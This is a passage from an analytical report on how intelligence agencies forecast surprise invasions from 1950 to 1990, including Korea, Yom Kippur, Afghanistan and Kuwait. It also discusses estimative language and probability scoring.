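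China had also given warnings in late September. Its acting chief of staff told the Indian ambassador that China would never let American forces reach its territory, and Chinese and Soviet contacts in Moscow said that it would intervene if foreign troops crossed the 38th parallel. The US Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, said that intervention would be "sheer madness". Dismissing such threats can be reasonable, because a government that means to stay out has good reason to make them too. Dismissing them became much harder to justify once the Americans had Chinese prisoners. On 30 October General Charles Willoughby, the intelligence chief of the American commander Douglas MacArthur, flew to Korea, questioned 16 of them and pronounced them "stragglers". The CIA suggested that the Chinese had come to guard hydroelectric plants on the border.

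Analysts kept raising their estimate of how many Chinese soldiers were in Korea but hardly changed their view of why they were there. In early November the official count was about 34,000. On 28 November, four days into the offensive, MacArthur reported 200,000, which Rose considers still badly wrong. Rose writes that the first armies crossed into Korea on 13 and 14 October, while most histories give 19 October. Whichever date is right, China had already decided to intervene when MacArthur told Truman on 15 October that there was little chance of a large intervention.

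Thomas Patton, who had worked on Korea at the CIA in 1950, thought this account unfair. In *A Personal Perspective* (Patton, 2002), he recalled that intercepted messages went to a single unit and that other analysts could not use them in published work. Reports came in single copies, so his team of ten kept notes on index cards. Nobody had the evidence laid out in order, as a historian can now arrange it. The team also wrote a weekly summary of signs that the war might spread. Truman valued it enough to have it sent to more officials, although Patton admits that it contained few conclusions. He was writing from memory after fifty years. His objection helps explain why analysts in September didn't see all the evidence, but it doesn't excuse Willoughby, who had talked to the prisoners himself.

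### Yugoslavia, 1951, and Sherman Kent's odds

During the Korean War, American officials worried that Stalin would have Yugoslavia's communist neighbours attack it, because its leader, Tito, had broken with him in 1948. On 20 March 1951, the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate, NIE-29, which concluded that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility".

Sherman Kent sat on the Board of National Estimates, which had approved the wording. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, because he and his colleagues had understood the odds to be much lower. Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant, and their answers ranged from odds of 20 to 80 up to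 80 to 20.

No attack came in 1951. The board member who had meant 20% would therefore have a Brier score of 0.04, and the one who had meant 80% would have a score of 0.64, although both had signed the same sentence. NIE-29 can't be counted as a false alarm or as a sound judgement that an attack was unlikely, and the same is true of any estimate that uses such a phrase instead of a number. The agencies kept using the phrase. *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (1951), a follow-up dated 4 May, found no new evidence of a Soviet decision and repeated that an attack was a "serious possibility".

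As a remedy, Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, proposed that analysts use "possible" only when they could not estimate the odds, and never with an adjective such as "serious" or "distinct". When analysts could estimate the odds, they were to choose from five expressions with fixed meanings.

| Expression | Probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
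| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

Kent treated "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not" and warned readers that it meant about a one-in-four chance that the event would happen. By that standard, the CIA's "not probable in 1950" allowed for a substantial chance of Chinese intervention, but it is impossible to tell whether the agency meant that.

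Kent's scheme is weak at low probabilities, where governments most need precision. Grabo thought a 10% chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor was enough to get the fleet dispersed, but in Kent's vocabulary it would appear as "almost certainly not", which would persuade few admirals to move a fleet. A 15% chance has no expression because it falls between the bottom two ranges. Stating the number would avoid both problems, but Kent's colleagues resisted even the fixed words. His opponents, whom he called "poets", thought he was giving language a bogus precision and pointed out, fairly, that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway. *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* (Wark) reports a survey whose respondents generally agreed on the meaning of "probable" but disagreed considerably on other terms. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled for nagging his colleagues.

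### Czechoslovakia, 1968

Alexander Dubček became leader of Czechoslovakia's Communist Party in January 1968 and began to allow free speech and real elections. The CIA (2009) published an account of its warnings about Moscow's reaction. In late April its analysts thought the Soviet leaders had "grudgingly accepted" the reforms, and in May they interpreted troop movements in Poland as sabre-rattling. On 17 July the CIA's estimates office told the agency's director, Richard Helms, that it knew "no way of foretelling the precise event" that might set off an extreme Soviet reaction. Soviet forces then called up reservists and took over civilian trucks under cover of an exercise. In early August, CIA analysts wrote that the Soviet high command appeared to have finished preparing to intervene if the political leaders thought it necessary.

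By then Soviet and Czechoslovak leaders had met and issued a friendly communiqué, and the crisis seemed to be over. An American satellite was photographing the area, but its film came back only after the invasion. The pictures showed Soviet vehicles painted with white crosses to distinguish them from identical Czechoslovak ones.

Soviet leaders decided on 18 August to invade Czechoslovakia. Two days later Helms told President Johnson that an emergency meeting of the Soviet leadership, together with the military alert, most probably meant an invasion. Johnson replied, "Dick, that Moscow meeting is to talk about us." He knew that the American and Soviet governments were due to announce arms talks the next day, but Helms did not. About 250,000 troops began to enter the country on the night of 20 August.

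The CIA concluded that it had given ample warning of the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia throughout the summer of 1968 and had never withdrawn it. But the agency was judging its own performance, and it conceded that most American analysts had continued to expect restraint. Telling a government that an army is ready to invade is useful, but it is not a forecast that the army will invade. The NSA history *From Spring, into a Long Winter's Night* answers "yes and no" to whether this was an intelligence failure. Johnson's national security adviser, Walt Rostow, was convinced that an invasion was imminent but couldn't say when it would happen. The same history quotes a complaint that there were too many intercepted conversations to make sense of.

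The decision to invade came late, which limits how much anyone could have known beforehand. A forecaster who gave an invasion even odds on 5 August would have looked hesitant afterwards, but may have been as well informed as most people in the Kremlin. Rostow correctly predicted the invasion but not its date. That omission probably mattered little to the American government, which had no plans to fight for Czechoslovakia, but the timing of an attack was critical for Israel five years later.

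### Egypt, Syria and Israel, 1973

Israel had a small standing army and relied on calling up reservists before a war. It had taken Sinai from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967, in a war that followed Egypt's closure of the Straits of Tiran. Egypt and Syria wanted the land back and attacked in 1973. The attack does not strictly fit this report's definition of invasion, since most of the territory they attacked was legally their own. This report includes it because it is the best-documented surprise of its kind.

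Israeli military intelligence assumed that Egypt would not go to war until its air force could strike deep inside Israel, above all at the airfields, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. This assumption became known as "the conception", and reliable sources had supported it for years. In 1972, however, President Anwar Sadat of Egypt adopted a more modest plan, which no longer required the bombers that the Israelis were watching for. His army would cross the Suez Canal and hold a strip of Sinai under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles to force a negotiation.

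In the spring of 1973 there were more and more reports that Egypt was about to attack. In *Egyptian Military Intentions*, dated 20 April, CIA director Schlesinger (1973) passed on accounts that Sadat was talking more seriously about breaking the ceasefire. American diplomats in Cairo heard that Sadat had told visitors to expect an operation in June or July. The State Department's *Telegram From the U.S. Interests Section in Cairo* interpreted this mainly as an attempt to push Washington into action. On 5 May, in *Middle East Military Situation* (1973), the CIA doubted that he would try a major operation within six weeks. The State Department's intelligence bureau looked further ahead and called war "by autumn" a "better than even bet" in a memorandum later found by the National Security Archive (2013). These last two forecasts were compatible because they had different deadlines, and both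 were correct, since Egypt attacked on 6 October.

The Israeli defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, General David Elazar, prepared the army for war that spring. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, thought war was unlikely, and no attack came in May.

The autumn signs were more detailed. Brookings' *Enigma* describes King Hussein of Jordan's secret flight on 25 September to a guesthouse near Tel Aviv, where he warned Prime Minister Golda Meir that Egypt and Syria were planning to attack. *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (Penney, 2012) quotes a CIA report of 29 September that laid out a Syrian plan to retake the Golan with at least four divisions on an 80-kilometre front. Brigade commanders already had their orders. Egypt announced an exercise along the canal for 1 to 7 October. On the night of 4 October, the Israelis learned that Soviet advisers' families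 were leaving Syria, and Zeira later admitted that he had no good explanation.

Meir met her ministers and generals on 3 October. Zeira's deputy, Aryeh Shalev, told them that war did not seem likely, and nobody present disagreed. They scheduled a cabinet discussion for Sunday 7 October. On 5 October military intelligence circulated a long list of warning signs but judged, in paragraph 40, that "the probability that they intend to resume fighting is low". Five of the six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria apparently thought by then that war was certain or highly likely, but readers saw only the agreed sentence. A shared phrase had similarly concealed disagreement in 1951.

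American analysts did no better. In a joint report on 4 October, they called major hostilities "unlikely for the immediate future", which under Kent's scheme would have meant about one chance in four. On 6 October, the CIA's daily bulletin called a Syrian attack "suicidal".

A well-placed Egyptian source met the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service in London, and at about 4.30 that morning Zeira reported that war would start at 18.00. Meir approved full mobilisation at 9.25 but for political reasons refused a pre-emptive air strike. The attack came at about 14.00, nine and a half hours after Zeira's warning. More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

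### The Agranat Commission and the spring alarm

The Israeli government appointed a commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. Its partial report, published in English as *Israel* (1974), gave three reasons for the intelligence failure. Military intelligence had clung to the conception. Zeira had assured the army that he could always give enough notice to call up the reserves. His analysts had received many warnings and explained them away as signs of a defensive deployment in Syria and an exercise in Egypt. The commission also faulted the army for having no detailed plan to hold both fronts with regular troops alone. It found that Elazar should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of that week and recommended his dismissal. It cleared Dayan and praised Meir for ordering full mobilisation.

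These three do not include the popular explanation that the spring alarm was costly and embarrassing, and that Israel's leaders were therefore unwilling to repeat it in the autumn.

There is some evidence for this. Shalev reminded Meir that his branch had been right in May, and having won that argument against the defence minister made the branch harder to contradict. But Zeira had also rated the risk low in the spring, so the branch had raised no false alarm that could have taught it to distrust its own warnings. If anything, the episode made Zeira, who was already sceptical, more confident and gave him more authority.

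The alarm of spring 1973 may have been smaller than people remember. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) uses minutes of Israeli government and general staff meetings to argue that nobody in them thought war was imminent in April or May, and that reservists were called up for an Independence Day parade. It also rejects the claim that Egypt had been about to attack and was deterred by Israel's measures. On this account, the leaders told the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer, which was an excellent forecast, but then failed to act on it. The study adds that Libyan and Iraqi aircraft had reached Egypt in April, which met the conception's condition for war. If so, analysts who still relied on the conception in October should already have been worried by its own standard.

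Israeli photographs from early October showed about 850 Syrian tanks near the front, up from 250 in the spring, and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries, up from two. There was therefore more reason for alarm in October than in the spring.

Egypt's repeated threats and exercises probably did more to dull the warnings than Israel's spring preparations. Penney notes that Sadat had "cried wolf" for two years, threatening war without starting one. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*, an intern at the NSA, the American codebreaking agency, told the CIA on 4 October that war was coming. The CIA's Middle East expert replied in effect that Egypt had held such exercises in both previous years. The Americans discounted the warning even though they had not mobilised anyone in May and had no embarrassment to avoid. But they relied heavily on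 Israeli judgements, so their agreement is not independent evidence.

Discounting a repeated threat is reasonable up to a point. If, for illustration, Egypt had massed troops ten times without attacking, a standard rule due to the mathematician Laplace would put the chance of an attack the next time at 1 in 12, or about 8%. The rule adds one to the number of attacks and two to the number of occasions, then divides the first by the second. "Low" would be an honest description of that chance, but it would not settle whether to call up the reserves. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Yom Kippur War*, Elazar's deputy, General Israel Tal, told him before the war that if Tal was wrong, they would have spoiled some holidays and wasted money, but if Elazar was wrong, they would face disaster. At 8%, a call-up is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent in an attack is more than about twelve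 times the harm it does.

Elazar partly accepted this way of thinking. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* notes that he put the regular army on high alert on 5 October, although Zeira considered war extremely unlikely. He and Dayan then overestimated how long those troops could hold without reserves. *Interlude*, a study of the alert, adds that Israelis feared a full call-up would lead to escalation. That fear and the overestimate had little to do with the spring.

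### Whether anyone could have done better

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at the RAND research institute, gave the best-known explanation of such surprises in *Pearl Harbor* (1962). She distinguished signals, the evidence that pointed to the coming attack, from noise, the evidence that was irrelevant or misleading. In 1941 the Americans were reading Japan's diplomatic messages and had many signals. They also had reports that suggested attacks on South-East Asia or the Soviet Union, and commanders in Hawaii were worried about sabotage. The signals became easy to pick out only after the attack. She concluded that no country could count on clear warning and that defences should not depend on it.

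Wohlstetter's idea fits 1973 fairly well. Keeley (2023) cites an account in which American analysts faced "thousands" of separate reports before the war. Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, accused the Agranat Commission of dwelling on signals picked out in hindsight and neglecting the rest. Some of the other signals were deliberate deception. Syria dug its tanks in as if for defence, and a Lebanese newspaper printed planted stories about neglected Soviet equipment at the canal. Shlaim contrasts Wohlstetter with Barton Whaley, who studied the German attack on the Soviet Union in 1941 and argued that good deception reduces ambiguity by making the wrong answer look certain.

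Noise is a poor explanation for the failure in Korea in November 1950, when little of the evidence was still ambiguous. Analysts who begin with a firm theory can explain away a prisoner as easily as a rumour. Noise also fails to explain why American estimators came so close to the truth in May 1973, when they wrote that if Egypt did attack, it would be despite the likely military result and not "in hope of military gains". CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* asserts that the agency's analysts never explored the possibility of a war fought for political ends at the risk of losing, but the May estimate shows that somebody did, though they didn't apply the idea in October.

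Richard Betts, a political scientist, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable because each remedy creates new problems. If analysts warn at lower probabilities, they raise more false alarms and leaders stop listening. If an agency appoints a devil's advocate to argue against its estimates, colleagues soon treat the objections as a ritual. If several agencies give rival estimates, a leader can pick the most convenient one. Betts also thought that the worst mistakes usually come from leaders who reject or ignore what they are told, which reforming the agencies would not fix.

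This is hard to dispute as a statement about the long run, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will sometimes give a low probability to an attack that then happens. But it doesn't show that any particular failure was inevitable, which has to be judged case by case.

In *The Watchman Fell Asleep* (2005), the Israeli scholar Uri Bar-Joseph blames much of Israel's surprise in 1973 on a few people. Israel had secretly planted listening devices in Egypt, which its leaders counted on to warn them of an attack. Bar-Joseph argues that Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, refused to switch them on in time and let his superiors believe they were working, so that they took the silence as reassurance. Zeira denied this. If Bar-Joseph is right, a different intelligence chief might have given Israel days of notice instead of hours. His explanation works less well beyond Israel. MacArthur's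 staff made a very similar error in Korea in 1950, which suggests that leaders' confidence in a theory is dangerous regardless of who they are.

Erik Dahl, a former US naval intelligence officer, compared failures with successes in *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013). Six months after Pearl Harbor, American codebreakers worked out that Japan would attack Midway and roughly when, and Admiral Nimitz believed them and laid an ambush. Dahl concluded that general warnings are common but seldom change anything, and that preventing an attack takes precise intelligence about it and a leader willing to listen. This partly conflicts with Grabo's view that poor analysis causes more failures than poor collection. The North Korean invasion of 1950 supports Dahl, since nobody was intercepting North Korea's signals. The CIA report of 29 September 1973 supports them both, because it was about as precise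 as warnings get but did not change the estimate. Dahl's second condition is hard to assess in advance, though it's easy to call leaders receptive after they have acted.

After the 1973 war, Israel tried to prevent another intelligence failure by building up rival centres of analysis, as the Agranat Commission had recommended, and by setting up a devil's advocate department in military intelligence. When Sadat flew to Israel in November 1977 to begin peace talks, military intelligence still thought the visit might be part of a deception plan.

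## Afghanistan, Poland, the Falklands and Kuwait, 1979–2003

Israeli intelligence failed to foresee Sadat's attack in 1973 and raised a false alarm about him in 1977. Over the next two decades, American and British officials made both kinds of error. The invasions of Afghanistan, the Falkland Islands and Kuwait surprised them, and they raised alarms about invasions of Poland, Saudi Arabia and, in 1994, Kuwait again that never happened. These cases help test the popular idea that agencies tend to follow one kind of error with the other.

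### Afghanistan, December 1979

Afghan communists seized power in April 1978 and soon faced a rebellion across the countryside. The Soviet Union sent them weapons and advisers, and American analysts had to judge whether it would also send its army. MacEachin (2007), in *Predicting the Soviet Invasion of Afghanistan*, compared what those analysts wrote with Soviet records that came out later. He had a personal stake in the comparison. In 1979 he ran the Strategic Warning Staff, which looked for signs of Soviet attack, and he proposed sending the president a formal alert in a memorandum of 10 August, *Soviet Options in Afghanistan* (1979).

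The Americans knew about the build-up. In March 1979 rebels and mutinous soldiers took over the city of Herat. Two Soviet divisions near the border, normally at between a tenth and a third of full strength, then called up reservists and began to train. Together with nearby airborne troops, they would have made a force of about 30,000, roughly the size of the one that invaded nine months later. The CIA concluded that Moscow "would be most reluctant" to send large ground forces, because the troops would get stuck and the invasion would damage relations with India.

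In CIA's *A Review of Intelligence Performance in Afghanistan* (1984), William McCaffrey, a retired general, described three camps at the agency that disagreed about a Soviet invasion. Specialists in Soviet politics thought an invasion would be irrational. Specialists in Afghanistan thought Moscow could not tolerate the collapse of a communist government next door. Analysts of the Soviet military thought the generals saw arguments for and against invading and would not oppose a decision to do so.

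On 14 September the CIA's director, Stansfield Turner, warned President Carter that Moscow might be about to decide to send its own troops, though probably in small steps. Two weeks later the agencies jointly reported that Moscow could send anything from a few battalions to about one airborne division to guard Kabul and other cities, or it could fight the rebels across the whole country. The second option would take more divisions than the neighbouring Soviet military district had. The agencies thought Moscow would sooner abandon the Afghan communists than fight on that scale.

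The actual invasion force was between the two in size, with two ground divisions and about two airborne divisions. MacEachin argues in his CIA study that analysts had in effect ruled out this middle option, so they interpreted each new movement as part of the small one. In early December a Soviet infantry battalion arrived with anti-aircraft guns at Bagram, an air base near Kabul. Most analysts at a meeting on 11 December thought it had come to protect the base or cover an evacuation. A few pointed out that the rebels had no aircraft. The guns could only be of use against the Afghan air force, which was supposed to be on Moscow's side.

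Analysts had also underestimated the Soviet air force's capacity. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, they calculated in August that flying in a single airborne division would "severely tax" Soviet transport aircraft. In December the Soviets made 250 to 300 flights in about three days.

In his second alert, on 19 December, Turner called further reinforcement "likely soon" and added that preparations for something much more substantial "may also be under way" (State Department, *Alert Memorandum Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, 1979). According to a footnote, such a memorandum was "not a prediction". The head of the NSA, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, was much clearer. He telephoned Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, on 22 December to say that a major intervention would begin within 72 hours, and again on the 24th to say it would begin within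 fifteen hours. The airlift began that night. On 27 December Soviet troops killed the Afghan president, Hafizullah Amin, who had been asking Moscow for soldiers to protect him. His death ended any consent he had given, and the two divisions crossed the border around the same time.

The intelligence agencies judged their own warning generously in a 1980 study, the State Department's *Interagency Intelligence Memorandum Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*. They claimed to have given at least ten days' notice that the Soviet Union was prepared to invade, so no key policymaker "should have been surprised". Nearly all of them, including Carter, were surprised. The alert of 19 December came five days before the airlift and about nine days before the divisions crossed, and "prepared to invade" described only ability, as it had in the case of Czechoslovakia. McCaffrey thought Afghanistan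 was "by no means an intelligence failure", except that analysts were reluctant to accept that a massive intervention was likely. That is a large exception, because the analysts' task was to judge how likely an intervention was.

Soviet records suggest that an analyst who called an invasion of Afghanistan unlikely in September 1979 may have described the mood in the Kremlin quite well. At a Politburo meeting in March, Soviet leaders agreed that they could not lose Afghanistan, but the next day they agreed not to send troops. Brezhnev concluded that the time was "not right", but let the army prepare. A few men around the KGB chief, Yuri Andropov, seem to have won Brezhnev's approval for the invasion only on about 8 December.

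This excuse doesn't apply to the two weeks before Christmas, when Soviet leaders had made their decision and troops were arriving. MacEachin mainly criticizes analysts for having been surer of what Soviet leaders would decide than the leaders were themselves. He had worried about this at the time. In a memorandum of 29 October 1979, *USSR-Afghanistan*, his staff noted that the Soviets seemed to have positioned themselves to make a larger move on the ground.

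### Poland, 1980–81

Strikes in the summer of 1980 produced Solidarity, a Polish trade union that the Communist Party did not control. At the end of August a Soviet commission proposed raising four divisions near Poland to full readiness, so an invasion was a real possibility. In early December Ryszard Kukliński, a colonel on the Polish general staff who spied for the CIA, reported that eighteen divisions, most of them Soviet, were to be ready to enter Poland by the 8th under cover of an exercise.

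American officials raised the alarm this time. On 3 December Carter sent Brezhnev a private warning and made a public statement. On 7 December the White House announced that Soviet preparations for a possible intervention appeared to be complete. No invasion followed. The Americans worried again during another exercise in the spring of 1981, but the Soviet army stayed out.

On 13 December 1981, Poland's leader, General Wojciech Jaruzelski, imposed martial law instead, using Polish soldiers and police to arrest thousands of Solidarity's members. This surprised Washington, although Kukliński had passed on the plans for martial law before he fled to the West that November. In an earlier study of the Polish crisis, MacEachin found that few people had been allowed to see Kukliński's reports. Analysts also doubted that Polish conscripts would act against other Poles. They assumed that a crackdown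 would need Soviet troops, so they watched the Soviet divisions for warning. As in Afghanistan, what happened was not on the list of possibilities. A forecaster who had put the chance of a Soviet invasion at 5% that December would have scored very well on that question, but the forecast would not have warned Solidarity of martial law.

Brzezinski and others believed that the American warnings of December 1980 helped to keep the Soviet army out of Poland. Soviet and Polish leaders met in Moscow on 5 December, and the Polish party leader, Stanisław Kania, later recalled telling Brezhnev that an invasion would set off a national uprising. Brezhnev agreed to wait. He had already received Carter's message, but the stronger announcement of 7 December came too late to influence that meeting. The prospect of fighting the Poles while the war in Afghanistan was already going badly is enough to explain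 the decision. The American warnings may have contributed, but probably not much.

By the end of 1981, there was little threat of a Soviet invasion of Poland left to deter. Three days before martial law, Andropov told the Politburo that the Soviet Union would not send troops even if Solidarity took power. Jaruzelski maintained for the rest of his life that he had imposed martial law to prevent a Soviet invasion. The minutes of the Politburo meeting make this hard to believe, though he may not have known what was said there.

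### The Falklands, 1982

Argentina landed troops on the Falkland Islands, a British territory that it claims, on 2 April 1982. A committee under Lord Franks concluded in January 1983 that the British government could not have foreseen the invasion, partly because the Argentine junta had decided on it very late. The last full British intelligence assessment, from July 1981, had expected Argentina to begin with diplomatic and economic pressure and to use force only if it lost hope of a peaceful transfer of the islands. Officials then waited for the pressure to increase gradually, but the junta invaded without taking most of the steps they expected.

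British intelligence also had few people watching Argentina. *Between Franks and Butler*, a study of what British agencies learned from their wars, summarises the committee's findings. In October 1981 the Joint Intelligence Committee, which draws up Britain's assessments, asked for more information about Argentine intentions, but nobody provided more staff or money. When Argentina invaded, the foreign intelligence service had one officer for all of South America, the codebreaking agency had one analyst covering the South Atlantic, and nobody was following Argentine military movements.

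Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, told the Franks inquiry that she had never expected an invasion because it was such a stupid thing to do. Doug Nicoll, a senior intelligence official who reviewed past British warnings, had just found that analysts tended to make this mistake, assuming that whatever would restrain Britain would equally restrain a country ruled by one party or one leader. The invasion was disastrous for the junta, but how badly it would go was little help in predicting whether it would happen.

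In late 1977 James Callaghan's government worried that Argentina might use force against the Falklands and secretly sent a submarine and two frigates to the South Atlantic. No attack came. Franks found no evidence that Argentina ever learned of the ships, so they probably didn't deter an attack. The junta had probably either never planned to attack or dropped the idea for other reasons, which makes this a clearer false alarm than most.

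### Kuwait, 17 July to 2 August 1990

Iraq ended its eight-year war with Iran in 1988 with debts that took up seven-eighths of its oil income. Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) were pumping more oil than they had agreed to, which kept prices low, and Kuwait wanted Iraq to repay its wartime loans.

The CIA's director, Robert Gates, told Congress in 1992 that the agency had expected Iraq to leave its neighbours alone for two or three years. "We provided them with a message of reassurance," he testified, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why the U.S. Didn't Know*, "and we were wrong." In November 1989 the American military's Defense Intelligence Agency also thought Iraq was unlikely to attack Kuwait before 1993, though its analysts had written a scenario for an Iraqi invasion of Kuwait. Central Command, which ran American forces in the region, was rehearsing a defence of the Arabian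 Peninsula against Iraq in the last week of July 1990, while the Iraqi army gathered.

The table below draws mainly on Shellum's *A Chronology of Defense Intelligence in the Gulf War* (1997). Watch levels run from IV, a potential threat, to I, a clear and immediate threat.

| 1990 | Events in Iraq and Kuwait | American assessments |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Saddam Hussein threatens Kuwait and the UAE in a speech; Kuwait goes on full alert | First unconfirmed reports of troops in southern Iraq |
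| 19 July | Two Iraqi divisions move towards the border | DIA's senior Middle East officer tells his director that this is "not a rehearsal" |
| 20 July | Tanks and artillery gather 30 miles north of Kuwait | DIA digest: major force unlikely, small incursions possible |
| 21–22 July | Parts of two more armoured divisions arrive; 305 modern tanks and 198 guns in place; over 3,000 vehicles drive south | No supply units seen on the 21st; watch level rises to III |
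| 23–24 July | Iraq starts to build a supply site near the border | Central Command raises its watch level to II |
| 25 July | Saddam meets the American ambassador | DIA: Iraq could take all of Kuwait in five days, but probably won't |
| 26–27 July | Kuwait partly stands down its army; Iraqi supply columns head south | DIA digest: tensions are subsiding |
| 30 July | Iraqi forces remain in place | DIA digest: some military action likely "if Kuwait is resolute" |
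| 31 July | Iraq and Kuwait begin talks in Jeddah | DIA: Iraq "may consider" taking what it can't get by negotiation |
| 1 August | Talks collapse; artillery moves into attack positions | Watch level I; DIA and Central Command call an invasion imminent |
| 2 August | Iraq invades and quickly takes the whole country | |

Estimates of the number of Iraqi troops differ. *When Will We Listen?* (Mitzel, 1997) gives 30,000 on the border about two weeks before the invasion and 100,000 at the end of the buildup. Al-Monitor reports more than 100,000 by 25 July. British military attachés drove down from Baghdad on 20–22 July and noted the badges of 17 brigades. Analysts in London worked out from the badges that all eight divisions of the Republican Guard, Saddam's best troops, were involved.

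### Charles Allen's warnings

Charles Allen, the National Intelligence Officer for Warning, was responsible for alerting the government to approaching wars. Histories of the crisis describe two formal notices from him. In a "warning of war" on 25 July, he put the chance of some kind of Iraqi military operation at better than 60%. On 1 August he issued a "warning of attack", meaning he thought the invasion was about to begin.

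Allen's forecast can be scored because he stated a probability, which is rare in this history. If he meant 60%, his Brier score was 0.16. An analyst who wrote "unlikely" that day and meant it as Sherman Kent had, about one chance in four, would have scored 0.56. Allen's probability for the invasion was 2.4 times the analyst's, which is only modest evidence in his favour from a single case. He also deserves credit for making the forecast eight days before the invasion, when most of his colleagues disagreed. But "some kind of operation" could have meant a raid as well as a conquest.

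Most officials that week thought the build-up was a bluff by Saddam to get money and higher oil prices. Others expected a limited seizure, perhaps of Warbah and Bubiyan, two Kuwaiti islands that Iraq claimed, or of the Kuwaiti part of the Rumaila oilfield. Allen and a few others expected Iraq to take much more. Allen told Mitzel that the force was far larger than Iraq would need for the oilfield.

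Bluffing was a sensible explanation for Iraq's troop build-up on 19 July, but it became less convincing as supplies arrived. A state that wants concessions has good reason to mass troops in plain view, and this seemed to be working, because Kuwait and the UAE agreed to produce less oil. On 21 July the tanks had no supply units with them, which fits a bluff. By 23 July the Iraqis were setting up a supply site, and by 27 July the Republican Guard's supply columns were on the road. A bluffing state has less reason to make such expensive preparations. Yet DIA's published digest for 27 July reported that tensions were subsiding.

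### What Arab leaders and the ambassador reported

Joseph Wilson, the deputy at the American embassy in Baghdad, gave his account in an oral history published by ADST, an association that records American diplomats' memories. On 25 July, Iraqi officials took Ambassador April Glaspie to see Saddam without notice. Saddam had just told President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt by telephone that Iraq would take no military action as long as negotiations continued, and he told Glaspie the same. "All the Arabs were telling us this was a bluff," Wilson recalled, and they advised the Americans to do nothing. As late as 31 July, Mubarak and King Hussein of Jordan were still assuring Washington that Saddam's threats were only words.

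Saddam's promise applied only while the talks continued, and they broke down on 1 August. When Wilson complained after the invasion that Iraq had broken its word, the foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, answered that the negotiations had failed and so the military option was open. Wilson thought this a poor excuse, because one failed meeting doesn't end a negotiation. Still, anyone who took the promise literally should have become more worried on the evening of 1 August.

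Glaspie later took much of the blame for telling Saddam that the United States had no opinion on his border dispute with Kuwait. Wilson defends her, saying that this had been American policy for decades and that she had no new instructions. He thinks more harm came a few days later, when her superior, John Kelly, had to admit publicly to Congress that no treaty obliged the United States to defend Kuwait. Kelly believed that Saddam had already made up his mind by the time he met Glaspie, but that the United States might have influenced him if it had been "more forceful and shriller". Neither man is impartial, since both were diplomats defending their own conduct and a colleague's, but Aziz also said that Iraq had not been seeking American approval.

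### What analysts missed and what officials discounted

Charles Powell, Thatcher's private secretary, said that before Iraq invaded Kuwait "we knew where every tank was", but that analysts misjudged Saddam's intentions because they believed what he had told other Arab leaders. Britain had no agents in Iraq, and the Iraqis kept their orders off the radio, partly by using buried cables, as the Americans had taught them to do during the war with Iran.

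Most analysts failed to change their minds as the evidence changed. DIA's written assessments of 20 and 25 July called an attack unlikely. The Joint Intelligence Committee in London, which received the American intelligence only on 24 July, judged that it could not rule out Iraqi military action in the "medium term" but that Saddam was concentrating on the talks. The CIA went further and thought an attack "highly likely" within days if Kuwait did not give in, according to *Between Franks and Butler*. That was a good forecast, but its value depended on knowing whether Kuwait would give in and how much would satisfy Saddam.

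Officials therefore had contradictory advice, some of it from the same agency. On 27 July, the day DIA reported lower tensions, its senior Middle East officer and several analysts told Kuwait's ambassador "unequivocally" that Iraq was going to invade. The officer warned his director on 30 July that Iraq wasn't bluffing, and on 31 July that its force could also take eastern Saudi Arabia. According to a Department of Defense chronology, the Bush administration received an intelligence warning on 27 or 28 July that Iraq might invade. Betts had described this situation, in which a leader with several estimates can choose the most convenient one.

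Secretary of State James Baker later wrote that nobody expected an attack because "no realistic calculation of his interests could have foreseen a full-scale invasion". Saddam had told Glaspie that if the United States humiliated Iraq it would respond, "however illogical and self-destructive that would prove". Arab and Western officials also believed that Arab states did not attack one another. Kuwait's government, which had the most to lose, shared that belief, since it sent some of its troops back to barracks a week before the invasion. Thatcher later admitted that her government had perhaps allowed "the wish to become father to the thought".

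The low probability that officials gave to an invasion only partly explains why they did so little. A force large enough to defend Kuwait could not have arrived within a week, and the Gulf states did not want one. But a blunt public threat would have had very little downside, and by the reasoning about precautions it was worth making even at a 10% probability of invasion, let alone 60%. Instead the United States sent some tanker aircraft to exercise with the UAE. America's allies had worried throughout that spring and summer that it would overreact.

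Mitzel argues that the invasion should have looked nearly certain by 17 July from Saddam's speeches alone. By then Saddam had accused Kuwait of waging economic war and of stabbing Iraq in the back with a poisoned dagger, and had promised "effective action" if words failed. This is probably too strong, because the July accusations also covered the UAE, which Iraq never invaded. In April Saddam had threatened to burn half of Israel if it attacked Iraq, and Israeli intelligence correctly read this as deterrence. Mitzel studied the speeches before one invasion and did not count threats that came to nothing, so he can't say how often such language is followed by war. Allen told him that the speeches had not been a defining part of his own analysis, which rested on photographs of the troops.

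Mitzel also cites 1961, when Iraq claimed newly independent Kuwait and Britain sent troops before any attack. He treats the episode as proof that the British had judged the threat correctly, although Iraq never attacked and historians still argue over whether it was going to.

### Saudi Arabia in 1990 and Kuwait in 1994

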